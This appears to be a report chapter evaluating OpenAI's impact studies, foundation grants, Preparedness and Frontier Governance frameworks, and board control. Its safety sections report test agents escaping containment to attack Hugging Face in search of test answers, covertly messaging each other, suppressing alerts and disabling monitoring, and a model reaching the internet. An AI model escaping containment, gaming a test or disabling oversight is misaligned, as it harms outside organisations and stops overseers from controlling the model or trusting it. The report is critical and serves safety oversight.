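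OpenAI has taken part in at least one study of whether ChatGPT harms its users. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers didn't randomize how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so the trial could compare versions of it but couldn't show whether people would have been less lonely without it.

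### A trial of an AI tutor

Education is one of the easier areas in which to measure impact, because schools already test their pupils. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, which reports a randomized trial of its Gemini tutor. Pupils used the tutor in teacher-led sessions for eight weeks. Because access was randomized, the difference between the groups' mathematics scores is an estimate of the tutor's impact.

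The pupils with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, which lets researchers compare trials that used different tests. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.26 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind equated it with more than a year of typical progress, which is a very large gain for eight weeks.

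The trial shows impact only for these pupils, on this test, over this period, so it can't show whether they will remember the mathematics a year later. Because teachers led the sessions, the result reflects the combined effect of the tutor and the teaching, and a pupil using the tutor alone on a phone might gain much less. Google DeepMind also has an interest in its own product succeeding, although randomization limits how much that could affect the result.

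Stronger pupils gained the most, so although the average rose, the tutor probably widened the gap between the best pupils and the rest.

Other trials from the same year give reason not to generalise from this result. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the Khan Academy learning website in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils made similarly small gains with and without its AI tutor, which they seldom used. At a US university, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The three trials tested roughly the same idea and found, respectively, a large benefit, almost no added benefit and substantial harm. A company that wanted to know what its tutoring did for people would need many such trials in different settings, and would need to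 publish the bad results too.

### What the Foundation funds

OpenAI also pursues its mission by giving money away. In April 2025, while planning its restructuring, it convened an independent Nonprofit Commission to consult community groups and recommend how OpenAI's philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues". OpenAI's board received the commission's report that summer and called it "valuable input", but did not say which recommendations it accepted.

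The Commission asked OpenAI to support community organisations directly, and OpenAI responded with the $50 million People-First AI Fund, which it tied to the Commission's input in *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025). Nearly 3,000 organisations applied. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025, almost all of its grant money that year, and $9.5 million to a further group in 2026. A second fund of the same size followed, and the Foundation announced its grants to 163 nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

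The Foundation then began to make larger grants. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the dangers of advanced AI. This would include the first part of an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, for which Taylor gave no deadline. By October the Foundation's website listed three priority programmes, which no longer included jobs and the economy.

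Its main grants differ a good deal in what they promise:

| Grant | Amount | Stated goal | Type of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | Help 163 US nonprofits explore AI | Output |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Create and preserve open scientific datasets | Output |
| Weather and crop-disease forecasts | $60 million | Deliver forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years | Reach |
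| Hepatitis C care | $100 million | Double cure rates in four US states | Outcome |

The hepatitis C grant has the clearest test of benefit. A cure has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease have not had treatment. Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* describes a plan to use AI to search records for patients who have dropped out of care, so that staff can contact them. The programme will start in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

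Doubling the cure rate would be an outcome, but to estimate the programme's impact, the Foundation would need to compare the four states with similar ones. If the annual cure rate rose from 10% to 20% of patients in the four states and from 10% to 14% in the similar states, the programme's impact would be about 6 percentage points rather than 10. That would be the effect of all $100 million spent on finding patients, and some of the money might have worked as well without AI. A good test for a charity with OpenAI's mission would give some clinics the money and staff without the software, to measure how much the AI added.

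The farming grant has a target for reach, 100 million farmers, and better evidence behind it. In *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced plans to support forecasts of monsoons, heat and crop disease in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa. It cites randomized trials in which farmers who got timely forecasts changed what they planted and when, and calls the evidence that this can raise incomes "promising". The grant costs 60 cents per farmer, so the forecasts need to help only a small share of them. If one farmer in 20 acted on the forecasts and earned an extra $20, the average gain would be $1 per farmer reached. The most useful number to track is therefore how many farmers change a decision, which could be far below 100 million.

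The science grants will take the longest to assess, but the case for their impact is unusually explicit. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. If this is right, little or none of the data would exist without the grants, and most of what researchers achieve with it would count as impact, shared with everyone else who contributed. One grantee, OpenADMET, will run competitions in which AI models predict how drugs move through the body before the measured results are revealed. These competitions will show within a few years whether the data improves predictions, well before any medicine reaches a patient.

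The Foundation is unlikely to be able to measure the impact of its People-First grants directly, because the money is unrestricted and recipients can choose any company's AI or none. Some recipients report striking outcomes. One, the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, used AI for back-office work and helped its partner schools triple the number of students receiving mental health services. Without comparison schools, nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to AI. Under Ebrahim and Rangan's framework, a small legal aid office would only have to show that it helped its clients, but a funder with hundreds of recipients could compare them with some of the thousands of applicants it turned down.

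The grants are also relevant to the word "all" in OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* limits the People-First fund to US charities that work mainly in the United States, where about 4% of humanity lives. The farming grant goes mostly to much poorer people, and in October the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation invited cities around the world to apply to a $50 million programme for better public services. Makanju writes that technological progress should be measured by how many people benefit from it. That is a good corrective to measuring progress by benchmarks, but counting beneficiaries leaves out how much each person gains and whether anyone else loses.

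### The payout rate

A common way to judge a rich charity is its payout rate, the share of its assets it gives away in a year. The Foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, a payout rate of 0.025%.

This makes the Foundation look worse than it was. It had only about $14 million when the year began and received its stake at the end of October, so its grants for the year came to nearly three times its opening funds. The plan announced in March 2026 gives a fairer figure:

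| Grants or planned spending | Assets | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| $41 million (2025) | $167 billion (end of 2025) | 0.025% |
| $1 billion (year from March 2026) | $167 billion (end of 2025) | 0.6% |
| $1 billion (year from March 2026) | $200 billion (estimate, September 2026) | 0.5% |
| $8.35 billion (hypothetical) | $167 billion (end of 2025) | 5% |

The last row shows how much a 5% payout would be. US law requires most private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, to distribute about 5% of the value of their investment assets each year. They have until the end of the following year to distribute it. Congress introduced a minimum payout in 1969 because it worried that rich donors were taking tax deductions for money that then sat in foundations for decades.

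The rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is a public charity. This category includes schools, hospitals and organisations with broad public support, and it has no general minimum payout. That status made sense for OpenAI in 2016, when it was a research laboratory funded by donations, but makes less sense now that nearly all of the Foundation's wealth comes from one company and its main charitable activity is making grants. However, the Foundation could not simply become a private foundation, because private foundations and their insiders generally may not hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them, which would be hard to reconcile with controlling OpenAI Group.

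The payout rate is also a poor indicator when the assets are shares in a fast-growing company. At OpenAI's reported November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake diluted to 20% would be worth $250 billion, and $1 billion in grants would be 0.4% of that. The rate would have fallen even though the Foundation was giving no less, and a crash in the share price would raise it just as misleadingly.

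### Whether the Foundation is giving too slowly

Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the 5% rule does not apply but uses it as a yardstick. It notes that the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive that September. It finds this pace especially surprising because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the Foundation's leaders believe that, they have little time to make grants that could help society prepare.

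The Foundation has sped up since then. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It had reached its target about four months early, at least in commitments.

A new foundation has good reasons to start slowly. To pay out $8 billion or $9 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would have to give as much as the Gates Foundation, which has more than 2,000 staff and decades of experience. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and was advertising more than 20 jobs, including one to build its system for making grants. Granted AI, a website for people seeking grants, notes that large foundations often spend six to twelve months on such preparations before they take applications. A foundation that gives money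 away before then could easily favor the applicants who are best at asking for it.

The Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend, because almost all of it is in shares that don't yet trade on an exchange. It could sell some to private investors and still control OpenAI Group, because that control comes from its special voting rights. But selling early can mean missing out on large gains. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $500 billion to $1.25 trillion in 13 months. Some of that rise came from new investment, but each share has probably about doubled in value. A $1 billion grant in October 2025 would have used up shares now worth around $2 billion. Waiting was the better choice if $2 billion now will do more good than $1 billion would have done then.

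That is probably true only for some causes. Research on Alzheimer's disease, one of the Foundation's first programmes, will still be worth funding in 2030, perhaps with better AI to help. Work on AI resilience, such as detecting engineered diseases or testing models independently, loses much of its value if it comes after the dangerous models do. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. If OpenAI caused a disaster, its shares would collapse just when the Foundation most needed money to repair the damage. The Foundation might sensibly sell some shares early and spend quickly on resilience, while building up the science programmes more gradually.

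### Whether grants replace company spending

Not For Private Gain's other main criticism is that the Foundation may be paying for things that OpenAI Group would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft were also founding partners and appeared to contribute from company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have joined in the same way, the Foundation's money had no impact on RAISE US and instead saved OpenAI's shareholders an expense, with about three-quarters of the saving going to investors other than the Foundation.

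OpenAI Group pays for some public work itself. In September it committed $1 billion to help protect essential US services from cyberattacks through AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The Foundation planned to invest the same amount in total in its first year, although access to OpenAI's own models presumably costs the company less than its customers pay for it. In August the company also awarded grants to 14 independent projects on AI policy. The Foundation has therefore not taken over all of OpenAI's giving, and RAISE US is a single case.

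The Foundation could settle most such doubts by checking before each grant whether OpenAI Group's competitors pay for the same thing out of company funds and, if they do, explaining publicly why OpenAI's charity should pay instead. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, testing of OpenAI's models is more credible when OpenAI Group does not choose and pay the testers, though having the Foundation do so is only a partial improvement because its wealth consists of OpenAI shares.

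OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. At the November valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, much more than any grant so far. New shares would spread that cost across all shareholders, but taking the stake from the Foundation would cost it more than sixty times what it planned to invest in its first year.

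## Safety thresholds and promises to stop

Evidence of benefit comes from observing what happens to people who use a product. Waiting for such evidence would be too late for some dangers, so OpenAI also tests its models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and it has set levels of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. In 2026 one of its models reached the highest level for the first time, before OpenAI had written the safeguards for it.

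### The Preparedness Framework

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers risks of "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if there is a plausible way for it to cause such harm, if tests can measure it, if the harm was out of reach before advanced AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. Three kinds of ability qualify, and each has two thresholds:

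| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training to create a known threat | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
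| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI keeps five other abilities on a watch list without thresholds, including acting for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. It dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

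Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker might get around refusals. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.

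OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. Unless the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reverses his decision, he determines how much danger is acceptable, and he is also responsible for the company's revenue.

At the High level, OpenAI can keep developing a model under tight security, but can't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet determined what those safeguards should be, so for all three abilities it said it would "halt further development" until it had.

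The standard for High is hard to apply. Ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of danger equally well. The framework lists possible safeguards and ways to test them only as illustrations, and it sets no maximum probability of harm.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good when criminals can use a similar one. But if every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab could lead the others to lower their safeguards.

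The self-improvement category also conflicts with OpenAI's plans. OpenAI aimed to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to its definition of a Critical danger. An executive who met that target might therefore have to stop work.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two frameworks overlap but differ in several ways:

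| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Legal compliance |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Abilities with defined levels | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, loss of control |
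| Models covered | Frontier models for release, and some used only inside OpenAI | Mainly released models |
| Rule at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic halt, but no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The newer document covers smaller disasters and has levels for loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also covers manipulation, though OpenAI has not yet decided how to assess it. For biology and cybersecurity, the document's top two tiers largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical.

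Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older one. It objects, for example, that OpenAI now says only that it "may" consult outside experts. This comparison is a little unfair, because the older promise of outside testing applied only when OpenAI thought a release warranted it. The missing halt rule is a more serious weakness. According to Not For Private Gain, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as the framework these fines apply to. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to leave its strictest promise out of that document.

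OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 version appears to remain in force alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. The April 2025 version predates OpenAI's restructuring and doesn't mention that the company now has two boards.

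### The promise to stop competing

The Charter contains a different kind of trigger, which depends on another developer's progress. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The aim is to prevent a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as an example of what might trigger the promise.

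The example has a probability and a time limit, but the Charter doesn't specify who would estimate the probability, what makes a project value-aligned, or how far behind OpenAI would have to be. Suppose OpenAI's directors gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gave OpenAI a 70% chance. The rival would meet the example condition, but OpenAI could argue that the rival would not get there first. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over computers and staff, and competition law might restrict such a deal between two large companies.

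These questions are now practical. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and in November Anthropic's best model roughly tied with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. If Altman's forecast is right, Anthropic probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI by the end of 2028. OpenAI would then have to decide whether Anthropic, its main competitor, was safety-conscious enough to deserve its help, and it would have a commercial reason to say no.

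OpenAI could also avoid the promise by saying it has already built AGI. If Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, no other project can come close to AGI before OpenAI does, and the promise has arguably lapsed, though a remark at a product launch would be a strange way to end such an important commitment.

The Charter's promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how the company regarded it. OpenAI does not appear to have explained since then how it would apply the promise. Instead, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act together, with governments changing the labs' incentives, so that safety keeps up with capability. A joint slowdown is more realistic because it would not require OpenAI to hand the lead to a rival. However, it needs other companies to agree, whereas OpenAI could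 keep the Charter's promise on its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

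OpenAI says that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

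Critics argue that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Not For Private Gain's timeline shows that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' reasoning on these tests. Much of this comes from OpenAI's own disclosures.

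The incident exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved as Critical, so the rule to halt development did not apply. Many of the safeguards for High models did not apply either, because they take effect only at release and these models were still in testing. The framework does require protection against misbehaving High models in "large-scale internal deployment", but it does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a test with hundreds of agents counts.

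OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could weaken the company's control over every other risk. Yet it put the relevant abilities on the watch list, where no score would trigger a halt. The testing method added to the danger, because measuring what a model can do without safeguards means running it without them. A lab that tests this way needs containment strong enough for the worst result the test might reveal.

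### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a new model that had played no part in the July attack. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

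According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

Whether this satisfied the rule to halt development depends on when the rule took effect. If it took effect on 1 September, OpenAI never had to halt, because by then it considered the safeguards ready. But the Frontier Governance Framework describes a more cautious practice, in which OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that standard, the rule applied from 7 August, and OpenAI continued some development in the meantime.

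Not For Private Gain's main objection is that OpenAI improvised. The company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. OpenAI could answer that the rule only required it to specify safeguards, not to publish them in a new edition, and that it had specified them by the time it restarted the large run. That may satisfy the rule's wording, but it defeats much of its purpose, because a company that writes the standard while a valuable model is awaiting release can tailor it to that model.

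OpenAI published some evidence that the safeguards worked. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, models had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

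These are large improvements, but neither result shows that the remaining risk is small. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as account monitoring, would have to stop that attacker. The strength of a record of no bad behaviour also depends on the number of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which is a high rate for a company that runs thousands of agents.

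Monitoring is the second line of defence, and Constantin estimated that it adds about 20% to computing costs. Not For Private Gain also cites a report in The Information that Astra uses a technique that makes its reasoning harder to monitor. If that is true, OpenAI weakened one of the safeguards it was relying on.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work, its preparedness team, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

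### Safety cases and outside assessors

OpenAI paused again less than three weeks after releasing Astra. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The second pause is evidence that containment had failed again, but also that OpenAI had become more willing to stop, since in June it had let tests continue after a warning.

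OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

The company has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. Under a threshold, work continues until a test reveals a danger, so it can continue despite a danger that nobody thought to test for. A safety case shifts the burden of proof by requiring a convincing argument before work goes ahead. The work that led to the Hugging Face attack might not have met this requirement, since OpenAI would have had to explain beforehand why its containment would hold.

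OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that labs should require such documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft. By November OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. An outsider would still need to know who can reject a safety case and how often that happens.

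Outside researchers could help answer such questions. They have usually tested models shortly before release, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, concluded that outsiders need to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

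Altman promised such access on 12 September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
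| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The arrangements are short and limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under agreed rules of access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

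Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The terms he quotes give Apollo some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters because in July the most useful information might have been an employee's account of a warning that managers had ignored.

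### Counting incidents

One indicator of safety is how often a company loses control of its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 such incidents during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them.

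OpenAI says it has been open about the problem. Pusateri pointed to its technical reports, the independent reports it has supported and its new system for identifying agents that act against instructions. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for not disclosing some incidents, such as thinking them too minor to announce or giving victims time to fix their systems. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders can't tell how many of the undisclosed ones were minor.

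The total is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because it depends on how many tests were run and how hard the company looked for incidents. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would be alarming, but the same number in a hundred million would suggest that control usually works. If a lab had 200 incidents one year and noticed 20% of them, then improved its monitoring and noticed 80% of 100 incidents the next year, its recorded total would double from 40 to 80 although the real number had halved.

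Agents can distort the count themselves. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that some agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A board that rewarded managers for a low count would make the distortion worse, since the easiest way to lower the count is to stop monitoring.

A more useful report would give the number of incidents per million hours of agents' work, grade them by severity, and state how many OpenAI found before an outsider did. It would also give the time from the start of each incident to its discovery, because stopping a job within 35 seconds of an order helps only if someone knows to give the order. In July, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were behind the attack.

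## Who controls the company

Test results and incident counts are of little use unless someone can act on them. At OpenAI, that power formally belongs to the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, who choose OpenAI Group's directors and can stop the release of a model. The nonprofit's board had even wider powers in November 2023, when it used them to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job five days later.

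### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. It announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give a day-by-day account:

| November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
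| 17 | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigns as president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
| 18 | News outlets report that the board wants both men back, under pressure from investors and employees. |
| 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. |
| 20 | Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threaten to join them unless the board reinstates both men and resigns. |
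| 21–22 | Altman and Brockman return. Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo form a new board. |

Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but the employees' letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, which made their threat to leave credible. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it. Much the same research would have continued at Microsoft, which had no duty to put humanity first, so even directors who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

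The employees also influenced who joined the new board. In their letter, they named Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as one of two people they wanted as lead independent directors. He became the new board's chair and now chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Altman had no seat on the new board at first but later regained one.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI had protected its mission from the wrong people. "Amoral drift" is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way companies lose their social commitments. In their theory, a bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to make the company more profitable and less scrupulous. Each shareholder knows that their own few shares will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors who fear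 such a bid drop the commitments before one is made.

The usual way to protect a company's mission is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI had done. In November 2023, however, the pressure came mainly from Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and supplier, and from employees with a stake in its future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". A hypothetical engineer with a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $2 million would lose more than three years' pay if a crisis halved the share price. Employees and big technology companies have unusual leverage because AI companies depend heavily on scarce staff and on those companies' computers.

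The board may have lost partly because it handled the dismissal poorly. According to Brockman, Murati was the only executive who knew of it in advance. The board did not specify in its announcement what Altman had been less than candid about, and employees attacked the process as well as the decision in their letter. A board that had explained its reasons and had a permanent successor ready might have kept more of the staff. The episode is strong evidence that legal authority was not enough for this board, but weaker evidence that no board could remove a popular chief executive.

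### What the Foundation controls

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had authority over the management of the whole business. The restructuring agreements left it with narrower powers, most of which depend on its Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up these shares.

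According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), other stockholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so stockholders could punish a director for putting the mission ahead of profit but not install their own candidate.

The Foundation can also vote its ordinary shares against a removal. If every share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, stockholders who want to remove a director need about 90% of the remaining votes. If the company issued new shares and the Foundation's holding fell to 15%, they would need about 78%. Issuing new shares therefore weakens the Foundation's control a little, even though its Class N rights stay the same.

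OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or amend its corporate governance guidelines. It also needs that approval to create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for its existing Class B stock, and to change its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly hurt the Class N holder.

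These rules mostly stop OpenAI Group from selling or diluting the Foundation's control. They do not give the Foundation a say in ordinary business, such as prices, advertising or the choice of chief executive. If the Foundation dislikes such a decision, it can try to persuade OpenAI Group's directors or replace them, though replacing them would be a drastic response to one decision.

The Foundation has no special authority over AGI either. OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". *Not For Private Gain* regards the loss of that promise as poignant, since governing AGI was the reason for having a nonprofit, but accepts that such a right might have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

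### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's strongest powers are over safety and security. On these issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when the release would be permissible under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

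The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. OpenAI must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

It is unclear how far that authority extends, because it depends on two documents that OpenAI has not published: a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. "Safety and security" might cover only a model's dangerous abilities, or it might also include lobbying on safety laws or the company's contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

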